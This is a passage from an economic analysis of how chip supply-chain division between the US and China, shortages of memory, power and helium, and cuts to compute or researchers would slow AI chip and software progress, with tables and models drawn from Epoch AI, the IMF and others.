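Chinese chip makers can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so Chinese engineers are trying to build one. Success would greatly benefit China, but the research would add little to what the rest of the world can do because it mostly repeats ASML's. People also carry less knowledge across the border. In 2022, new US rules barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and some engineers left their jobs there within days.

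Smaller markets make research more expensive per chip. If a chip costs $10 billion to develop and the company sells 5.9 million of them, it has to recover about $1,700 of that cost from each one. If it sells 1.5 million, it has to recover about $6,700 from each. These are roughly the numbers of AI chips that Nvidia and China's Huawei, respectively, will make in 2026. Engineers also learn more slowly how to prevent faulty chips when a factory makes fewer of them.

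A simple example shows how much duplication could matter. Suppose two blocs divide the world's chip research between them, and total spending stays exactly what it would have been without the division. Each bloc's useful research is then:

useful research = own share + usable fraction × other bloc's share

No progress is lost if each bloc can use everything the other discovers, but if neither can use any of it, each improves its chips with its own research alone. The table applies the idea-production equation to a 33-fold improvement in chips, which would normally take ten years.

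| Split of research | Usable fraction of the other bloc's results | Useful research | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | Half | 75% in each bloc | 2.2 years |
| 50:50 | None | 50% in each bloc | 5.8 years |
| 80:20 | Half | 90% in the larger bloc, 60% in the smaller | 0.8 and 4.1 years |
| 80:20 | None | 80% in the larger bloc, 20% in the smaller | 1.7 and 15.8 years |

The 80:20 split is closer to the present balance. American companies do more than half of the world's chip research, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe do much of the rest. Even with no sharing, the larger bloc's delay is less than half the 3.9 years that the chip-research freeze would cause.

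These figures are probably too high. Competing companies already keep secrets and repeat each other's work, so the only loss from a division is the sharing that it ends. The smaller bloc can also take apart the larger bloc's chips, read its patents and hire its former engineers. Copying usually costs less than inventing, so 15.8 years is an upper limit.

### What the trade models estimate

Economists have mostly studied the cost of division for whole economies. In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, Góes and Bekkers (2022) sorted countries into a Western and an Eastern bloc by how they vote at the United Nations. They simulated raising the cost of trade between the blocs by about 160 percentage points, enough to cut that trade by 98 percent.

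Góes and Bekkers assume that companies learn from the parts they import, and learn more from better parts. They set the strength of this effect so that their model roughly reproduced economic growth between 2004 and 2019. In the model, a complete division between the Western and Eastern blocs lowers real income by 2040 by 1 to 8 percent in Western regions, with a median of 4 percent, and by 8 to 12 percent in Eastern regions, with a median of 10.5 percent. If the blocs stop trading electronic equipment but continue trading other goods, real income falls by 0.4 to 1.9 percent, but China's electronics industry loses about as much productivity as it does in the complete division.

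In this model, nearly all of the West's loss comes from paying more for goods, and its innovation barely changes. Most of the leading chip companies are in the West, but the result offers little reassurance about chip progress because the model ties the rate of new ideas to population, regardless of what companies spend on research. It therefore leaves out what happens when a chip maker loses the sales that fund its research.

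*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, reached a less favourable result for the United States. It modelled six ways in which China, the United States and other countries might stop trading high-tech goods. It added up the costs of lost trade, of workers and capital moving to less productive industries, and of less knowledge from abroad. For many economies the total came to around 5 percent of GDP. Helge Berger, who led the IMF's work on China, said this was about ten times the estimated cost of the trade tariffs, according to Caixin's *IMF's Berger Warns China Tech Decoupling Would Hurt Global Economy* (2021).

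Cerdeiro and colleagues used research spending and patent citations to measure the flow of knowledge between countries. They found that research in other leading countries had added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to each country's productivity growth between 2000 and 2013. A country that lost all of this added growth for eight years would end up 3 to 4 percent less productive. If the United States and China separated only from each other, the United States would lose almost as much knowledge as China would.

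The two studies differ on how much the West learns from China. In Góes and Bekkers's model, a rich country has little to learn from a poorer supplier, while the citations used by Cerdeiro and colleagues suggest that American inventors do use Chinese research. The citations are more direct evidence, but Cerdeiro and colleagues had to scale down China's research spending because the raw figures implied implausibly large effects. Their result for the United States depends on how well they made that adjustment.

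A loss of GDP also has to be converted into a loss of research. If chip research shrank by 5 percent along with the economy, the 33-fold improvement would arrive four or five months late. Duplication is therefore likely to slow chip progress more than the general loss of income.

### The chip industry's own estimates

In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimated that if every major region made all its own chips, the initial investment would be about $1 trillion or more and chip prices would rise 35 to 65 percent. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, a price rise of that size would cancel 9 to 15 months of progress. This would be a one-time loss and wouldn't by itself slow later progress.

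The consultants had warned in 2020, in another report backed by the association, that a complete ban on sales to China would cost American chip companies 37 percent of their revenue. The association's members wanted subsidies for American factories and fewer limits on exports, so they had reason to welcome large estimates in both reports. Neither estimate accounted for the AI boom, which has since changed how much losing a Chinese customer costs.

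### What lost sales have done to research budgets

In the quarter ending July 2025, Nvidia sold none of its H20 chips, a model weakened to comply with US rules, in China. Its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, but its revenue from data-centre computing was 50 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The US government later allowed Nvidia to sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending October 2026. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

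Nvidia's revenue in that quarter was 103 percent higher than a year before, as Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. That puts revenue at around $116 billion, of which the licensed sales were about 2 percent. Nvidia probably won't lose even that much for now. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, concluded that production of AI chips has become the binding limit on new computing power. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia and TSMC can use most of the freed capacity to supply other customers.

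Equipment makers depend on China far more. The five largest spend about $12 billion a year on research, and roughly 40 percent of their sales in 2024 were in China, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up before the rules tightened. If these companies lost all of those sales and cut research in proportion, worldwide chip research would fall by about $5 billion a year, or 5 percent. Adding that loss to an 80:20 division with half the results shared would lengthen the larger bloc's delay from 0.8 to 1.1 years.

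### Huawei's chips and China's data centres

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compared the total computing power of Huawei's and Nvidia's 2026 chip production, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
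| Trillion 4-bit operations per second, per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| First AI chip with stacked layers of circuits | 2030 | 2028 |

The per-dollar figures compare Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI had to assume a price of $20,000 for the Huawei chip. The 3.4-fold gap equals about three years of progress at the recent rate, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate judgment that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The two chips provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

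Much of China's effort goes into recreating technology that already exists elsewhere. The memory maker CXMT is developing high-bandwidth memory two generations behind the best, and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Huawei also has to maintain its own programming tools. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

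Some of the separation is China's choice. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of these chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Ya Libnan. Together they have about two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make this year. This loss comes from finished hardware sitting unused rather than from duplicated research.

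*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

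The site also uses power inefficiently. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists a 170-megawatt power supply for computing, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H100 server draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and Nvidia's newer chips use even less per H100-equivalent.

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting computers abroad. Rentals will give them the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei's yearly output, and were expected to give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 may prevent that increase. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for exports of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and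 three other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips do. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap in models at several months or more. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap is probably larger.

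A lead in computing power gives a smaller lead in research speed. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival, but that might make its research only 1.9 times as fast, because experiments can't all run at once.

Knowledge about AI software also crosses borders easily. Chinese researchers can read American papers and train their models on American models' answers, and Americans can download and study Chinese models. In terms of the two-bloc example, the usable fraction is high for AI software and low for chip manufacturing, where much of the knowledge is in machines and the people who run them.

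That could change. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Washington and the American AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented computers and training on American models' answers at the same time. If the gap between American and Chinese models grows over the next year, part of the growth will be because the division slowed Chinese developers. Progress at the leading companies would slow only if they had been learning from Chinese work.

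### Whether rivalry makes up for the waste

Supporters of separate supply chains can reply that total spending wouldn't stay fixed. Governments fund more research when they fear a rival, and companies try harder when they can't buy what they need. Moretti and colleagues found that public research funding led companies to spend more of their own money on research. This supports the reply, since the effect came mostly from military research, which rivalry increases.

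Rivals may also try different approaches, and that research adds new knowledge instead of duplicating existing work. Huawei's chips are weak, so the company learned to connect 384 of them into one fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. Chinese AI companies have had to economise on computing, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports growing use of their efficient models.

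However, the extra spending would have to be large. In the 80:20 example with no sharing, the larger bloc would need to raise its research spending by 25 percent, or about $20 billion a year, to progress as fast as before. With half the results shared, it would need to spend about $10 billion more a year, which is nearly as much each year as the CHIPS Act provided for research in total. Most of the subsidies on both sides have gone to factories. Private research on AI chips has grown enough to cover the gap, but this growth came from demand for AI and would probably have happened without the rivalry.

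For the leading companies, a gradual division of supply chains would probably delay a decade of chip progress by between zero and 18 months. The delay is more likely to be near the low end because China now contributes little to the most advanced chips. It would grow if Chinese laboratories caught up and kept their discoveries to themselves.

### A sudden stop in Taiwan

The trade models describe economies that have had years to find other suppliers, so they don't capture the immediate effects of a war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there, including Nvidia's. It has factories in Arizona, but introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier, in *The economic costs of supply chain decoupling*, calculate short-run costs separately, partly because wages adjust slowly. Chip factories take even longer to adjust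 than wages.

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. AI companies could keep using the chips they already had, but after three years without deliveries they would have about a sixteenth of the computing power they had expected. If factories elsewhere supplied a tenth as many chips as last year, computing power would grow about 6 percent a year.

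The United States would suffer more than China at first, because Huawei now relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Even so, Nvidia's 2026 output equals what Huawei would produce in 26 years at this year's rate, so the American lead in installed computers would last for some time.

The loss to research is harder to estimate. TSMC's research budget is only about 6 percent of the world total, but no other company could quickly take over its work on new processes. If its engineers were scattered or killed, the factories might restart with older technology, and the delay would be longer than the three years needed to rebuild them.

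Because this case is unlikely but severe, forecasters should estimate it separately from the gradual division. If it has a 10 percent chance of happening over the next decade and would cause a three-year delay, it adds about 0.3 years to the average forecast but barely changes the median.

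## Checking whether power, memory or materials limit progress first

Shortages already limit how many AI computers companies can build, and they change how much harm a research cut does. If Nvidia could design a better chip but nobody could make enough memory for it, cutting Nvidia's design research would at first only slightly reduce the number of computers built. Cutting research that could ease the memory shortage would do more harm than the size of the cut suggests.

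AI computers need chips, memory and electricity in roughly fixed proportions, so the scarcest input sets the pace. A calculator on a Stanford course website turns this into a formula:

growth of computing supply = growth of the slowest input

The formula is a little too strict, because better technology can get more out of a scarce input. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a 9.5-fold increase. Their computing capacity rose about 17-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Computing capacity per watt therefore grew by about a third each year. Chip research still matters where electricity is the limit, as long as it makes chips more efficient.

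### Finding the scarcest input

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each chip component goes into AI chips. When AI uses a small share of a component, chip designers can get more by outbidding other buyers, but when it uses nearly all of the supply, they have to wait for new factories. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors. They used only about 12 percent of advanced logic, the silicon that does the calculating. Memory and packaging therefore probably limited AI chip production.

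The next table shows how long it takes to add new supply. The times for power equipment, grid connections and memory come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report by Spencer and Singh for the International Energy Agency (IEA). The times for materials are rough.

| Input | Time to add supply | Research that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | Batteries, data centres that can reduce their demand |
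| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Chips that need less power |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | Electronic replacements for conventional transformers |
| Memory | About 2 years for a factory | Taller memory stacks, AI models that need less memory |
| Advanced packaging | About a year to double, at the recent pace | Large rectangular panels in place of round wafers |
| Helium | Several years for a new plant | Recycling |
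| Gallium | 1–3 years at an existing aluminium-ore refinery | Recovery from waste |
| Rare earths | 2–3 years for a refinery, often 10 or more for a mine | Magnets that use less of them |

### Memory and packaging

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a forecast that this will reach 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026 and that the shortfall will narrow from 20 percent to 10 percent during the year. TSMC already knew how to do this packaging, so spending more solved most of the problem.

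Memory became the main limit in 2025. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the H200, and each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Spencer and Singh report that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to three weeks'.

The Korean company SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It has moved its plans for new factories at Yongin forward by 12 years and says even that won't be enough (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Investors, however, fear that new factories will produce too much memory (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). SK Hynix benefits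 when customers believe in a long shortage, so its forecast deserves some suspicion. Its contracts are better evidence because customers have already signed up for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

SK Hynix has plenty of money for research. Its operating profit was 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, two and a half times the minimum it expects to spend on new capacity this year. A cut in public research spending would hardly affect what it can build before 2030.

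Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory production can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. If new chips need 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2026 and 0.6 in 2027, roughly in line with OpenAI's efficiency gains, the world's AI computing power could grow about 2.5× in 2026 but only 1.8× in 2027.

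This matters for the compute slowdown. Compared with growth of 2.5× a year, its 1.6× would leave AI companies with 37 percent less research compute at the end of 2027. If memory had already held growth to 1.8×, the loss would be only about 13 percent. (The 25-gigawatt ceiling dates from early 2026, and memory makers have expanded their plans since. A single AI company can also escape it for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips.)

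### Electricity and grid connections

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 in 2030. The agency raised that projection to 1,000 in its November 2026 outlook, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The increase from 485 to 1,000 equals a constant load of nearly 60 gigawatts.

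Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. That total makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, and because developers will never build many of the projects. In Texas, large electricity users had asked for over 230 gigawatts by January 2026, although the state's demand has never exceeded 85 gigawatts.

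Idle chips are more convincing evidence of a power shortage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them. Some American developers are building their own gas power stations, which need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses to be reliable. But turbines are scarce too, so this may be no faster than waiting for the grid. Power seems to determine where companies can build and delays particular sites by years, while memory does more to limit the world's total computing capacity.

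Research could ease the power limit fairly soon, because part of the problem is how grids use their existing capacity. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by an average of 0.25 percent, with the reductions made during those peaks. To do this, data centres would need batteries, or software that can pause AI training without losing work. A cut to this research could reduce the computing power available to AI over the next five years by more than an equal cut to research on new transistors.

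### Helium, gallium and rare earths

Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from silicon wafers. The war in Iran has cut off about 30 percent of the world's supply, most of it from Qatar, and no other gas can replace helium at a reasonable price. A physicist told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. In 2025 it got nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). But by July 2026 the United States had become the main supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). A chemist interviewed by Marketplace in November hadn't heard of any plants closing,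 although one American chip maker said a supplier was rationing helium.

Chip makers can pay far more for helium than most other users, which probably explains why such a large loss has done so little visible damage. They have less protection against a second loss, because the US government finished selling its helium reserve in 2024 and Russia restricted exports in April 2026. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that the Energy Department declared helium a critical material in October, which makes more federal financing available to producers. Equipment that recycles helium would be a more lasting remedy, and chip makers now have a good reason to pay for it.

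Supplies of gallium and rare earths depend on China, which refines nearly all the world's gallium and about 90 percent of its rare earths. Gallium goes into efficient power electronics for data centres, and rare earths go into the materials that polish chips and the magnets in chipmaking machines. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025.

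Companies need little enough gallium, germanium and rare earths that they can stockpile them. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. That estimate doesn't cover rare earths, and a long ban on those could stop equipment makers from finishing machines worth thousands of times as much as the rare-earth magnets they lack. But none of these materials appears to limit AI computing today.

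### Whether larger projects slow growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that AI companies' computing power would grow more slowly as projects became larger, even if investors remained willing to pay. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion expansion needs new chip factories, which take four or five years. Spending increases tenfold four times across this range, and each increase adds about a year on average.

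Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had just over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI estimated that this would happen in about 2035.

Extra waiting accumulates because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. The delay is therefore longer than if each tenfold increase added only one year, which would give a total of less than two years. The table approximates Epoch AI's result by treating each 2.2-fold increase as one round of investment. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes about four months longer than the one before.

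| Round | OpenAI's compute at the end | Length of round | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | 1.0 years | Mid-2026 |
| 2 | $73 billion | 1.3 years | Late 2027 |
| 3 | $160 billion | 1.7 years | Mid-2029 |
| 4 | $350 billion | 2.0 years | Mid-2031 |
| 5 | $770 billion | 2.4 years | Late 2033 |
| Part of 6 | $1 trillion | 0.9 years | Late 2034 |

So far, growth has sped up instead. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. It also forecast internally that its data centres would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown about 11-fold since mid-2025, compared with the fivefold increase the table allows for. OpenAI may miss its forecast, especially if its revenue stays flat.

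Companies have ordered the next round before the last one finished, as SK Hynix's contracts for 2028 show, so the weak point in the argument is its assumption that investors wait. When orders overlap, a long lead time postpones the first delivery but needn't slow the deliveries after it. However, companies then have to commit money long before they know whether the investment will pay off.

Epoch AI anticipated some of this, noting that xAI had built its Colossus data centre in 122 days and that better tests of AI might let investors learn sooner what a new model is worth. It also thought lead times might grow by as little as four months per tenfold step. In the table's calculation, growth that slow would bring the trillion-dollar date forward to 2032, a little over a year later than with no increase.

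The longer delay could still happen later. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computers at the end of 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does, and Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. New factories, which take four or five years, would then be unavoidable. For the rest of this decade, a delay of about one year seems a better guess than five.

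### How shortages affect research

Shortages also reduce research directly, by making experiments more expensive. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so a fixed budget bought 23 percent less computing. If a laboratory also lost a quarter of its funding, as in the public cut, it could buy 42 percent less computing than before the price rise.

Universities are likely to feel the shortage first, because agencies normally set the size of a grant at the start and the money has to last for years. AI companies often have long contracts at fixed prices and can raise more money, but any computer they use for an experiment could be serving paying customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. The shortage doesn't explain all of that change,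 since OpenAI's customer base was also growing quickly.

Scarcity makes research on efficiency more valuable, though. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its new model design needed 93 percent less memory to keep track of a long text than its previous model. Methods like this ease the memory shortage without a new factory, and other companies can copy them within months. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Companies have used much of the saving to run longer and more demanding tasks, so total demand has kept rising.

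### Two limits at once

Suppose a company plans to open a data centre in January 2029, but the grid connection will be 18 months late and the memory will be 12 months late.

| What is late | Opening date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | January 2030 | 12 months |
| Grid connection only | July 2030 | 18 months |
| Both | July 2030 | 18 months |

The company waits for the memory and the grid connection at the same time, so the total delay is 18 months, not 30. Getting the memory on time would save no time, and getting the grid connection on time would save only six months. If a research cut also made the chips ten months late, the data centre would still open in July 2030. The delays would add up only if one wait had to end before the next could begin, for example if the memory maker couldn't start building its factory until it had its own grid connection.

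Forecasters who work with probabilities can also underestimate a delay by counting only the largest average delay. Suppose the memory and the grid connection each have an independent 50 percent chance of being 12 months late. Each alone would delay the data centre by an average of six months. The chance that at least one is late is 75 percent, so the average delay is nine months, which is still less than the 12 months from adding the two averages.

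## Estimating how AI software research responds to fewer people and less compute

Shortages of chips, memory and power limit how much compute an AI company can use for research, and a funding crisis can limit it further. How much this slows the company's progress depends on how well its researchers can work with less compute. If the company loses researchers instead, the slowdown depends on how well compute can replace them.

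An AI company's research budget pays mainly for staff and compute. Researchers use some of the compute for experiments, training small models to see whether an idea works. Some trains the company's next product, and a growing amount runs AI agents that write code and analyse results. The budget also buys training data, which may matter more than its cost suggests. Epoch AI raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

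### A formula for research output

Douglas and Verstyuk combine people and computers in a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = A × (computing power)^0.20 × (researchers)^0.80

The constant A stands for everything else that makes research productive. The two exponents are elasticities, so 1 percent more computing power raises output by about 0.2 percent, and 1 percent more researchers raises it by about 0.8 percent.

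Douglas and Verstyuk measured computing power using official figures on American investment in computers, which they converted into calculations per second. They measured the number of researchers using census counts of computer scientists and systems analysts. They compared the formula with six measures of output: AI papers, AI patents, the strength of chess programs, scores on two well-known tests of language and image recognition, and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

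The 0.20 comes from data on pay, not from a fit to these records. In theory, a business that divides its spending efficiently in competitive markets spends a share of its income on each input equal to that input's elasticity. American research organisations spent about 80 percent of the value they produced in 2017 on pay, which leaves 20 percent, or 0.20, for computers and other equipment.

With that weight, the formula accounts for 93 percent of the variation in patents, 88 percent in papers and 66 percent in image recognition. The periods of scarce funding known as AI winters don't stand out as exceptions. These percentages are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because computing power, researchers and output all rose for decades, and any two quantities that rise over time will match fairly well. The data do rule out research output growing in proportion to computing power,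 which doubled about every two years while papers and patents doubled every ten. They aren't enough to distinguish a weight of 0.20 from one of 0.30 with much confidence.

Test scores also improved much faster than the formula implies, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of the country's computers grew, while their calculation holds it constant. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022.

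If the formula is right, losing half the researchers reduces output by 43 percent (0.5^0.80 is 0.57), while losing half the computing power reduces it by only 13 percent. A tenfold loss of computing power reduces output by 37 percent. A university laboratory that loses a quarter of its researchers and a quarter of its computing power, as in the public cut, produces a quarter less. If it kept all its researchers and lost only the computing power, it would produce 6 percent less.

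Douglas and Verstyuk built the formula to describe growth, and it gives odd results when inputs shrink. Output measured as papers per year can fall, but output measured as the best chess performance so far can't, because programs don't get worse when their programmers leave. They point out this difficulty in a footnote. For a funding cut, it makes more sense to read output as the amount of new research done each year.

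### Why AI companies may depend more on compute

The 0.20 comes from organisations that study subjects ranging from soil to medicine. Few of them spend more on computers than on people, but AI companies do. By the same theory, Anthropic's spending on research compute and staff implies a weight of 0.59 for compute, and MiniMax's implies 0.75.

| Source of the weight | Weight on compute | Output lost with half the researchers | Output lost with half the compute |
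|---|---|---|---|
| US research organisations, 2017 | 0.20 | 43% | 13% |
| Anthropic's spending, 2025 | 0.59 | 25% | 34% |
| MiniMax's spending, January–September 2025 | 0.75 | 16% | 41% |

Spending shares are a rough guide for companies like these. An AI company that expects to grow quickly may rent more computers than it can use well this year, and the Anthropic figure includes lawyers and office rent as well as researchers. Much of the compute also goes to training finished models, which produces no new methods. Even so, losing compute would probably slow research at Anthropic more than losing people would, the reverse of what Douglas and Verstyuk's weights imply. Their original weights better suit university groups, which spend most of their grants on people.

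### Evidence that compute limits experiments

Researchers at AI companies say much the same. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each to imagine that AI had replaced every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original. This would give the company 900 times as much labour, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

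With a weight of 0.80 on labour, research would go about 230 times as fast. The five researchers guessed it would go 2 to 20 times as fast, which implies a weight between 0.10 and 0.44. Most of them said waiting for experiments to run would be the main obstacle, and one said experiments were already queuing for compute.

Five people can't represent the field, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. Thirty copies of one person may also be less useful than thirty different people. But even the most optimistic guess is less than a tenth of what Douglas and Verstyuk's weights imply.

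The effect of having fewer people or less compute depends on how easily labour can replace compute. A Cobb-Douglas formula assumes an intermediate degree of substitution. If the two are good substitutes, a company short of compute can make up much of the loss with more thinking, for example by planning its experiments more carefully. But extra labour achieves little without more compute if they are complements, like drivers and lorries.

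Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model indicates that they are substitutes. Their other model, which accounts for the size of the most advanced AI models of the time, indicates that they are complements. They included size because a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. If a company's compute grows tenfold but its models also need ten times as much, the company can't run any more of these large experiments than before.

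The data cover only four companies and ten years, so they can't show which model is right. The next table shows roughly how much the choice of model matters. It assumes labour and compute start out equally important. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other when their relative prices change, is set at 2 for substitutes and 0.5 for complements.

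| Labour and compute are | Output lost with half the compute | Output lost with a tenth of the compute | Speed with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 27% | 57% | 240× |
| In between (Cobb-Douglas) | 29% | 68% | 30× |
| Complements | 33% | 82% | 2× |

The answer hardly matters for a moderate cut in compute, but it matters a great deal for a severe cut, and even more for what happens when AI makes labour abundant. The five researchers' guesses of 2 to 20 times lie between the bottom two rows, which is some evidence that labour and compute are complements.

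Small experiments can also miss the ideas that matter most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, shows that the older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to predict text modestly well, but 29 times as much to predict it better. At the amounts of compute companies used in 2017, it needed about 77 times as much.

A laboratory that could run only the smallest of these comparisons would still have preferred the Transformer, but would have badly underestimated its advantage. Other inventions show no benefit in small models. One of Forethought's researchers suggested that training on human feedback, which made chatbots much more helpful, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company with little compute could test such an idea and reject it.

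Some research needs less compute, however. Gundlach and co-authors found that the choice between two standard training procedures, Adam and SGD, made about the same difference at every size they tried, and so did a group of later changes to the Transformer. Researchers can study such improvements at small sizes, so a compute cut would do the most harm to work on new designs.

### What happens with a tenth of the compute

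A 2026 analysis using a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates that an AI company whose research compute was cut to a tenth would progress about six times more slowly than one whose compute stayed level, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8 times. The estimate applies to a late stage of AI development, when AI already does most of the research work, and assumes that the company reduces experiments, AI agents and training in the same proportion.

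Effective compute is usually calculated as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but this formula is misleading when compute is cut suddenly. If a forecaster divides training compute by ten, the company's best model appears to lose most of its ability, although the company still has the model. If the forecaster instead counts all the training compute the company has ever used, which can't shrink, the cut looks almost harmless. This method also treats every new algorithm as if it improved training that finished years ago.

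The analysis avoids both mistakes by adding up effective compute as the company produces it:

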